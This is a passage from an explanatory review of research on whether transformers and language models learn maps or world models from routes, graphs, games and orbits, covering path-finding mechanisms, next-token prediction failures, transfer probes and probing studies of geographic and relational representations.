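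As in the mazes, a special token follows each connection. Cohen and colleagues compared these tokens' vectors after the first layer with coordinates from the *line graph*, which turns every street into a point and joins two points if their streets share a corner. If $d_i$ is the number of streets that touch street $i$, the normalised Laplacian of the line graph is the table

$$\bar L_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=j,\\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if streets } i \text{ and } j \text{ touch},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

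Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues vary slowly from one street to the next, so they can serve as coordinates, just as the slowly varying patterns in the previous section placed a ring on a circle. Finding these eigenvectors is called a spectral decomposition.

In the second layer, some attention heads focus on the connections at the current place and others on the connections at the target. Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into an algorithm that runs without the model, called Spectral Line Navigation:

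1. Compute coordinates for every street.
2. Measure the distance from each street at the current place to each street at the target.
3. Take the street with the smallest distance, and repeat from step 2 until the target is reached.

The six-corner town, with its streets AB, BC, AD, BE, DE and EF, can serve as an example. On a trip from C to F, the only street at the target is EF. With two coordinates, the distances are:

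| Street | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Distance to EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| BC | 0.50 | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| AD | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| BE | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0.52 |
| DE | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| EF | −0.50 | −0.31 | 0.00 |

The only street from C leads to B. At B, the algorithm compares AB, BC and BE, and takes BE because it is closest to EF. At E, it takes EF. The resulting route, C–B–E–F, is the shortest. With the first coordinate alone, DE and EF would tie at E, so the algorithm needs two coordinates for this town.

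The algorithm solved 99.32% of the test problems, almost the same share as the model. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs. For the others, Cohen and colleagues used more, apparently as many as each graph needed for the algorithm to succeed. If so, the algorithm would solve at most 99.32% of the problems with a fixed rule for choosing the number of coordinates. The similar accuracy isn't strong evidence that the model uses this method, since any nearly perfect path-finding method would have similar accuracy.

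The distances between connection vectors are better evidence. In the model with four attention heads, they had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the spectral coordinates. But this is an average over 100 shuffles of each graph. In a single prompt, a connection's vector can contain information only from connections listed earlier, so the model's coordinates must be rougher than the algorithm's.

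Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a model would fail if the graphs could have more connections than the model's vectors have numbers. With ten places, a graph can have up to 45 connections, and models with vectors of 64 numbers learned the task while those with 32 failed. The smaller model succeeded when the graphs had at most 25 connections, but failed at 35. This fits the prediction, though other methods might also need longer vectors to handle more connections. A direct test would move a connection's vector along one of the spectral coordinates and check whether the model changes its route.

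### Why the first step is so hard to learn

Two layers can therefore find short paths in small graphs of many shapes, but next-token training fails on one very simple shape. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, put a star-shaped graph in the prompt and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one arm. They trained models on 200,000 stars of the same size, with new labels and a shuffled list of connections each time. On new stars with $d$ arms, the models were right only about $1/d$ of the time, even though they had fitted the training data perfectly. A pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba failed in the same way.

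The failure arises because, during training, the model predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in its input. Suppose the correct path is centre–c1–c2–c3–c4. When the model has to predict c2, its input already includes c1. Only one connection leads outwards from c1, so the model can find c2 in the list without considering the goal. The same shortcut gives c3 and c4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

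Once the model has learned this shortcut, its only remaining error is at c1. To get c1 right, it has to trace the arm back from c4 through c3 and c2 before it writes anything, which is the hard-to-learn chain of lookups from the previous section. A model that stores one star in its weights can avoid this chain by using the layout of its embeddings, but that doesn't work here because every prompt has new labels.

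Bachmann and Nagarajan tested both parts of this explanation. When they supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, but accuracy was about $1/d$ when the models had to choose the first step themselves. They then trained models to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, so that each step had only one possible answer. Even small models trained from scratch solved this version. The networks can evidently trace an arm, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to do so before they write the first step.

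On the star graph, the model's first prediction is a guess, no matter how long it trains. This differs from the familiar problem of small errors accumulating even though each prediction is good. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Most of the taxi model's impossible turns are accumulated errors of this kind, rare mistakes on long rides.

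### Learning to work backwards

One remedy, teacherless training, hides the correct path by replacing the earlier steps in the input with dummy tokens, so the model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that most models trained this way could not fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, however, models fit the training data and also solved new problems, learning the steps nearest the goal first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, but accepts it as further evidence that supplying the correct steps during training causes the problem.

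Multi-token prediction leaves the correct steps in the input but also trains the model to predict steps beyond the next one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on star graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as choosing an arm at random, regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples.

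They worked out why in a simplified two-layer transformer, on stars whose arms have only two places beyond the centre. Take this prompt, with arrows and words added for readability:

```
3→7   6→0   7→2   3→6   goal 0   start 3
```

The correct path is 3–6–0, so the model has to output 6. It can do this by working backwards:

1. In the first layer, each token that matters attends to the one just before it. The final token, 3, picks up the goal, 0. In the connection 6→0, the 0 picks up the 6.
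2. In the second layer, the final token searches the list of connections for the goal. It finds the 0 in 6→0 and copies the 6 stored there.

Both objectives allow this solution, but they train the first layer differently. With multi-token prediction, the model at the final token must also predict the place two steps ahead, which is the goal. The goal always comes immediately before the final token, and in the simplified model the extra output reads directly from the first layer, so that layer gets a clear training signal to attend one token back. Once it does, the second layer only has to learn the matching.

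With next-token prediction, the training signal reaches the first layer only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The answer, 6, appears somewhere in the list but never in the goal's position. Huang and colleagues proved that, as a result, training at first pushes the first layer's attention in the wrong direction, away from the preceding token.

The proofs fix some of the weights and train the layers one after the other, but a standard eight-layer model trained on larger star graphs had similar attention patterns, which suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to the simplified case. Removing the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage of multi-token prediction. In binary trees, the path divides at every step, so knowing the previous node doesn't determine the next one. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but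 multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

Multi-token prediction doesn't solve every star, though. Teoh and colleagues compared it with other objectives on stars with two arms and paths of ten places, five arms and paths of five, and seven arms and paths of seven. Only next-latent prediction, which trains the model to predict its own next internal vector, did well on all three, solving close to 100% of each. The models had only 200,000 training examples, and Teoh and colleagues note that some earlier methods had done better with fewer labels and fresh graphs at every training step. Whether an objective solves the star therefore depends heavily on the size of the star and the supply of data.

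### Searching larger graphs

A model trained on star graphs of one size can succeed with one fixed chain of backward steps, but general search requires handling graphs of different shapes, with goals at different distances. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next place on a path through graphs with one-way links and no loops. Random graphs rarely require the model to look more than a step or two ahead, so models trained on them did poorly when the goal was further away. They therefore built a training set in which each search distance was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. After 883 million examples, a six-layer model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 places, including stars.

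This result limits the conclusion from Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. The model was trained only to predict the next step, yet it learned the decision that their models could only guess. It had thousands of times more examples, and its attention could cover the whole prompt in both directions. The mix of distances may matter too. When some goals are nearby, a model can improve by learning short chains first and then extending them. Stars of one fixed length don't include these easier problems.

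Saparov and colleagues traced how the models find paths by changing attention weights and parts of the input one at a time and recording the effects. The vector for each place stores a set of places reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If A's vector records that A reaches C, and C's records that C reaches E, the next layer can record that A reaches E. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. They found this pattern in almost all the examples they examined from the trained models, but not in an untrained model.

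In effect, the model computes parts of a reachability matrix for each new graph. Wang and colleagues' models stored reachability in their weights but mostly failed to join connections from different training paths. When the prompt contains all the connections, a transformer can learn to join them as it processes the input.

When models had eight layers and a fixed amount of training data, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 places, larger models showed no consistent advantage. Letting the model write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs. All of these models were small and trained from scratch, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models or other training methods would solve the problem.

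Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that two layers are enough for a transformer to write out a depth-first search on any graph. Depth-first search follows connections to unvisited places until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks. The first layer copies the previous token, so the token for the place a connection leads to also records where the connection starts. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to each place the current one connects to, but cancels the score if the search has already been there. Another head gives a lower score to the place the search came from, so the model backtracks only when it can't move to an unvisited place.

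For a single layer to do this in a graph with $N$ places and many connections, its attention would have to send one position an amount of information that grows with $N^2$. In a two-layer model, the amount for each layer grows with $N\log N$. Extra layers let the model check further ahead before each move. With $k$ layers, for $k$ of at least three, it can check whether the goal lies within $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, or 33 steps for eight layers. The distance roughly doubles with each added layer because, as in the models of Saparov and colleagues, each layer joins the stretches that the previous one found.

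Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the two-layer solution, but they fixed the first layer and parts of the second in advance and chose the starting values. The training examples all came from one graph shape, with its labels permuted in every possible way. The resulting model can search any graph with the same number of places. In an experiment with 16 places, it eventually chose a correct move in all of 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

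The two studies are compatible, because the models of Saparov and colleagues had to learn the first layer's copying step as well as everything else. The length of Ma and Sojoudi's vectors also grows in proportion to the number of places, and their experiments use at most 32 places. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer can carry out a simple search procedure and that gradient descent can complete it, but why ordinary training so often fails on larger graphs remains unknown.

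## Does the learned structure carry over to new tasks and unseen connections?

Nearly all the tests so far used the task a model was trained on, such as continuing a route or finding a path. A map should also help with other tasks. Someone who knows a town can learn from a few examples which corners have a postbox, whatever route they took to each corner. Researchers have looked for this ability by giving trained models small new tasks and by testing them on connections that never occurred in training but follow from others that did.

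### Learning a label for each place

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its data allow several. For a world with a finite number of states, the test works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the trained model (continue its training on a small new dataset) with 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
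3. Record the labels the model predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

In the six-corner town, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from A to E. A model that generalises by location should give both routes the same label every time, even if only one of them was in the fine-tuning data. Routes to B and E should get the same label only about half the time, since the labels are random. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label predicted after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

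$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big),$$

both rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to Othello and to an agent that moves left, moves right or stays in place on a line of up to five positions. They compared networks trained on next-token prediction before fine-tuning with untrained copies that were fine-tuned directly. The table includes results for the transformer and the LSTM, a recurrent network.

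| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but their scores were far from perfect. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks have only a weak bias towards the true state.

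The Othello results are hard to interpret because the untrained transformer does at least as well as the trained one on the probe, yet training helps with another task that depends on the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to predict which player had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training evidently taught the transformer something useful for transfer that the probe doesn't measure.

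Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better, citing correlations of up to 0.97 between transfer performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But they give only the size of each correlation, not its sign. In their published scores for all ten networks, the ratio's correlation with accuracy at judging whether black has more discs along the edge is strong but negative (−0.96), so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Leaving out one untrained network with an extreme ratio weakens the correlation to about −0.4. These results don't support using the ratio to predict transfer.

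### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise based on legal moves rather than state. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, while each end forbids one. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for other pairs. For Othello boards, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. Every other architecture showed a gap in the same direction. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

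This is a plausible effect of next-token training, which directly rewards knowing the legal moves. But the gap on the line could also arise because middle positions are, on average, closer together than positions in different groups. A network that gave nearby positions similar labels would show the same pattern. Grouping also doesn't rule out a map. The random-walk taxi model gives similar directions to corners with the same exits, and Beckmann and colleagues point out that this coexists with an accurate map.

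### Predicting planets without the law of gravity

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins to serve as a token. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in held-out systems.

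In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Five samples of the model's predictions gave these formulas:

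| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of them don't even depend on distance. A simple method that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

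Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it lacks Newton's law, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits the model's predictions, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample.

The task was also harder for the transformer than for the method that received the true state. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects the orbit, so it is hard to infer from the planet's positions. To compensate, the researchers included two labelled moments from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from their motion. That model still gave an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, so missing information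 about mass can't be the whole explanation.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin begins training with a random vector, so the model has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original model, the best linear probe of these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in each coordinate, and the points of a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A model with such a poor map of space can't accurately compute distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

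In experiments with simple waves, using fewer bins greatly improved the map. Doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and had a transformer predict the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this, because the model learned to continue from imperfect inputs. The loss was

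$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\big\|\vec r_{i+1}-f(\vec r_i+\sigma\vec\epsilon_i,\dots,\vec r_0+\sigma\vec\epsilon_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $\vec\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. With the best noise level, continuous prediction was more accurate than prediction with bins for every amount of training data.

What the model represented depended on how many past positions it could attend to. When it could attend to 100, linear probes explained about 99.8% of the variation in the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. This is consistent with a model that predicts as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it. When it could attend to only two, the probes explained about 90% of the variation in the ellipse and 99.9% in the force.

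Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A model that sees only two positions can't average over a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute something close to this pull.

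Only some of these changes depart from ordinary next-token training. With fewer bins, the model still predicts tokens. Continuous prediction replaces the probabilities for each token with a single numerical estimate, trained with squared error. Noisy contexts change the training inputs, though they could also be combined with tokens. The short attention window keeps the objective but restricts the architecture. It also made long-range predictions less accurate, so training for accuracy alone would not favor learning forces over learning ellipses.

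Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent forces under the right restrictions. They used probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning tests, so it is unclear whether the force-based model would learn new physics tasks faster. Their orbits were also simpler than the original ones because every sun had the same mass. The force per unit of planetary mass therefore depended only on position, and the model never had to infer a sun's mass from the motion.

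### Connections that follow from a rule

Transfer can also mean inferring a connection that never occurred in training. In the town, if going east from B leads to C, and west always undoes east, then going west from C must lead to B. A model that has learned this rule can infer the second move from the first.

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds of 1,024 states whose moves follow a rule of this kind but are otherwise random. They removed 10% of one move's transitions from training, choosing only transitions that can be deduced from the rule and the remaining transitions. The models are not given the rule, so they have to infer it from the other transitions.

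Both training methods use the same paths and ask the model to predict the same states, but only in next-state training does the input include the true intermediate states. For a path that starts at $s_0$ and takes moves $a_0$ and $a_1$, the model predicts the final state from $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1$. Compositional training hides the intermediate state $s_1$, so the model has to predict the combined effect of both moves from $s_0,a_0,a_1$. The test is always a single move from a given state. The table shows average accuracy on the missing transitions for four architectures, including transformers.

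| Rule | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| One move undoes another | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Two moves give the same result in either order | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| One move equals two others in succession | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Repeating a move four times returns to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Two moves always have the same effect | 100% | 100% |

Larger transformers, larger worlds and longer training didn't help next-state training with the first rule. With compositional training, transformers learned the training transitions within 1,200 steps but took about 16,000 steps to get half of the missing transitions right.

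A linear model suggests why hiding the intermediate state helps. Let a vector $x_s$ represent each state, let a matrix $M_a$ represent each move, and let a matrix $U$ turn the result into a prediction. Compositional training fits both $UM_bM_ax_s$ and $UM_bx_{a(s)}$ to the same target, where $a(s)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$. This encourages

$$M_ax_s\approx x_{a(s)},$$

so the result of a move resembles the vector for the place it reaches. If left ($L$) and then right ($R$) returns to the start from enough states, it follows that $M_RM_L$ must be the identity matrix. Now suppose that left leads from $t$ to $s$, and that the return move is missing from training. The vector for $s$ is then $M_L$ applied to the vector for $t$. Applying $M_R$ to it cancels $M_L$ and leaves the vector for $t$, which is the right answer.

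Unlike compositional training, next-state training does not push the vector produced by a move to match the vector for the place it reaches. Replacing every $M_a$ with $GM_a$ and $U$ with $UG^{-1}$ leaves all next-state predictions unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$, so the two vectors can be unrelated. In the trained linear models, their cosine similarity was 0.89 with compositional training and 0.00 with next-state training.

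The fourth rule failed because the second move in that world shuffled the states arbitrarily, which made a consistent set of vectors impossible. When the second move did nothing, or when the two moves gave the same result in either order, transformers recovered over 95% of the missing transitions.

Inferences that build on other inferences are harder. After training on paths of two moves, accuracy was 95% for missing transitions that follow directly from seen ones, 49% for those that depend on another missing transition, and 15% for those that require one more level of inference. Training on longer paths raised the last two figures considerably.

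Compositional training here departs from ordinary next-token prediction, because the model predicts states that never enter its input. But Detkov and Thomson got a similar effect in language models by rewording the training text. They fine-tuned models on family relations, using either "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models with 4 to 14 billion weights named 81% of the missing grandparents when trained on articles worded the second way, and almost none when trained on the first wording. The phrase "Dana's parent's parent" does state the answer in other words. In the abstract worlds, removing the paths that spelled out each missing transition in this way reduced accuracy from 92% to 50%.

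### Planning through missing connections

Detkov and Thomson also tested whether the inferred connections help with planning. They chose goals at most four moves away for which every shortest path used a missing transition. The score was the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or 0 if the agent never arrived. They tried three ways of choosing moves. The first was a search program that found shortest paths through the transitions the model predicted. The other two were policies, small networks that pick a move given the current state and the goal. One policy learned by practising on transitions the model predicted, and the other learned from the model's frozen state vectors.

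| How the agent chooses moves | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Search, where one move undoes another | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Search, where the order of moves doesn't matter | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Policy practised inside the model, average of four worlds | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Policy using frozen vectors, average of four worlds | 0.23 | 0.75 |

A perfect planner restricted to the seen transitions averages 0.26 across the four worlds, which include a simulated room and a scanned home. Planning with false connections can work worse than planning with missing ones. In the scanned home, search with the next-state model followed connections that don't exist and failed to reach 40% of the goals, while the restricted planner missed 4%.

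In the search experiments, a separate program does the planning, so the results show that the model's predicted transitions are right but not that a transformer can plan. The last row is better evidence of transfer. That policy trained only on goals whose shortest paths used seen transitions, so it could have learned about the unseen transitions only from the geometry of the state vectors.

### What a failed transfer can mean

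A model may fail at a new task because it lacks the structure. This is clearly true of the next-state models, which get the missing transitions wrong even when tested on them directly. A policy that uses their state vectors scores 0.23, hardly better than the 0.19 scored by one that uses random vectors.

A model may also have the structure without using it for a new task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, and a clear world map formed in its activity. Park then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Probes trained on the real cities also placed the new ones badly when the fine-tuning data included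 distances, with errors nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. A model trained with the invented cities included from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the map could accommodate them, but fine-tuning on distances stored them elsewhere.

Something similar happens within a single prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk over a grid whose squares were arbitrary words. The models' activity came to reflect the grid. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as "name the word two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. They were right only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The main difficulty was therefore using the grid they had inferred, not learning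 the rule. The models' activity also reflected the grid less accurately for words in the examples of the rule than for the same words in the walk, so part of the structure seems to have been lost between the walk and the new task.

Finally, a model may be able to fit the adaptation data without using the structure. Wang and colleagues' models missed indirect reachability because training never penalised them for it, and fine-tuning on a small dataset may not penalise a model for ignoring the structure either. A network might fit 100 randomly labelled Othello sequences using the board, the last few moves or the legal moves, and nothing in the data favours the board. The probe scores depend heavily on the amount of data. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 while its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. A low score may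 therefore show that the network tends to generalise in another way, which the test was designed to measure, without showing that it lacks a representation of the board.

Success on a task can mislead in the same way. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to predict the effects of their own actions. One agent, TD-MPC2, learned from images to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart, although it predicted its own internal state very poorly. When the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the predictions alone, it did much worse on both tasks.

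## Do general-purpose language models form maps from text?

Most of the models discussed so far learned from routes, graphs or games that researchers had generated, so the researchers knew what the training data contained. General-purpose language models learn from books, web pages and code. Their training data may include street directories as well as accounts of journeys, so nobody can attribute their geographic knowledge to the journeys alone. Most studies therefore describe a small invented structure in the prompt and ask the model questions about it. As with the mazes and graphs given in prompts, success is only indirect evidence about what training on trajectories produces.

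### Early tests

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama-2 models had learned geography in training. They ran place names through the models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation across places worldwide and 86% across the United States, but only 36% within New York City.

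A model that recorded only each place's country could also score well, because the probe could learn where the countries are. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. The error for the omitted country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probe put these places in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates, so the model seems to have some layout of its own. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing. Coordinates also don't show which places are connected, and the study doesn't establish whether the model uses them to reason about places.

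*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on the connections in six graphs, described as rooms, social ties or related objects. GPT-4 scored 0.99 on one-step paths, 0.82 on two-step paths and 0.55 on three-step paths. The models could list the connections in the prompt, but their plans included connections that did not exist or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues took this as evidence that the models did not understand the underlying structure, but the models could equally have represented the connections correctly and failed to plan with them.

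Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, found a similar gap in three older chat models, including GPT-4o. The models almost never wrote a correct route through a 10-by-10 maze, yet they correctly answered 30% to 75% of individual questions about much larger mazes. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulty combining separate skills. But guessing would score 25% on most of these questions, and occasional mistakes at junctions would make most long routes wrong.

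The 2024 study of taxi routes also included a logic puzzle about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement. Vafa and colleagues applied their compression test to such pairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and it recognised 56% of the statements that distinguish different states. The best compression score among eight models was 0.53. As with the taxi model, these scores don't show whether a model represented the seating wrongly.

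### Pairwise links or a coordinate system?

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, directly examined the internal activity of 11 open-weight models, with about 0.6 to 70 billion weights, in 14 settings that included family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question. Models with more than about 10 billion weights could usually infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

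There are two ways a model could store this family. It could keep the two links separately and combine them when a question requires it. Or it could give each person a position while reading, with Beth one generation below Alice and Carol two, and then compare positions. Qin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with what they call a mosaic experiment:

1. They ran the model on the prompt above and recorded its activity at every token and layer.
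2. They did the same for "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Here Carol belongs to Alice's own generation.
3. In the first recording, they replaced the activity for the last part of the prompt, from the second "has daughter" to "Carol", with the activity from the second recording. The words are the same in both prompts, but the model had read them after a different first relationship.
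4. They held this combined activity fixed, asked how Alice and Carol are related, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

If the model stores positions, the transplanted activity should place Carol in Alice's generation, and the answer should change. If it stores links, the transplanted activity carries only the fact that Carol is Beth's daughter, which is true in both prompts, so Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. The answers mostly matched the second prediction across models and settings, so the models seem to store relationships mainly as pairwise links. Qin and colleagues don't know why some answers, mostly in family trees, shifted towards the first prediction.

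The links don't belong to particular names. In another mosaic, the researchers replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and her granddaughter Fiona. The model then treated Alice, not Daisy, as Eve's mother. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's whole role in the family. The activity for a name $n$ in a role $s$ is roughly a sum,

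$$a(n,s)\approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(s),$$

which means that the difference between two roles should be the same vector for every name. Qin and colleagues estimated this vector from one name, then added it to the activity for a second name and subtracted it from the activity for a third. In most settings, the model answered as if the second and third people had swapped places. This arrangement suits new structures much better than the taxi model's, in which every intersection has its own learned direction.

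To answer a question, the model has to convert a name to a role, follow the links to another role, and convert that role back to a name. The researchers traced the first and last steps to separate, small sets of stored vectors that attention reads. When they changed the vectors that lead from Alice's role back to her name, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers, so someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had no coherent family tree, even though the edit had changed only how it retrieves one name.

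These interventions are strong evidence that the models use the links, but each structure has only three people and two links, so it has no loops or alternative routes. A layout might be more useful for a whole town, and small models trained on one fixed graph do sometimes form layouts. The experiments also measured immediate answers, but a model that writes out its reasoning first could reorganise the information as it goes.

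### A grid in the activity that the model fails to use

Lepori and colleagues found a grid in language models after a random walk, but the models made little use of it, since they struggled to apply a new rule to it. In an even simpler test, four open-weight models only had to give a valid next word in the walk. They usually succeeded when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they could continue it directly, but often failed when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their activity reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

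This task needs only one link, so difficulty combining links can't explain the failure. The failure suggests that a grid-like arrangement of activity can be a by-product of reading the walk. The models in the family-tree experiments may have done better because their prompts included each relationship in familiar words and a direct question about it, whereas a model reading a walk over arbitrary words has to infer the relationships. No study has compared the two formats on the same structure.

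Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out their reasoning. These models did better than the open-weight models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt listed the coordinates, so learning the rule was again not the obstacle.

### Training a language model on a city

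Further training on descriptions of one city comes closer to the taxi experiments. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city 100 km across, with roads 1 km apart and 1,024 named places. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of places. After seeing 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the rest with an average error of 0.11%. A probe could read a place's coordinates from the model's activity to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before training. The sentences contain almost everything needed to calculate a layout, so this shows that the model can combine local measurements, which is easier than discovering a layout from journeys.

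The second stage used shortest routes, written as instructions such as "go east on r3 for 3 km". Xia and colleagues then asked for routes between 200 test places:

| Training | Average error at start | Average error at end | Legal road choices | Exact shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only, none involving the test places | 49.3 km | 49.8 km | 88.0% | 0% |
| Layout first, then routes, none involving the test places | 5.3 km | 10.2 km | 94.8% | 0% |
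| Layout first, then routes that include trips between test places and other places | 0.06 km | 0.5 km | 96.1% | 83.6% |

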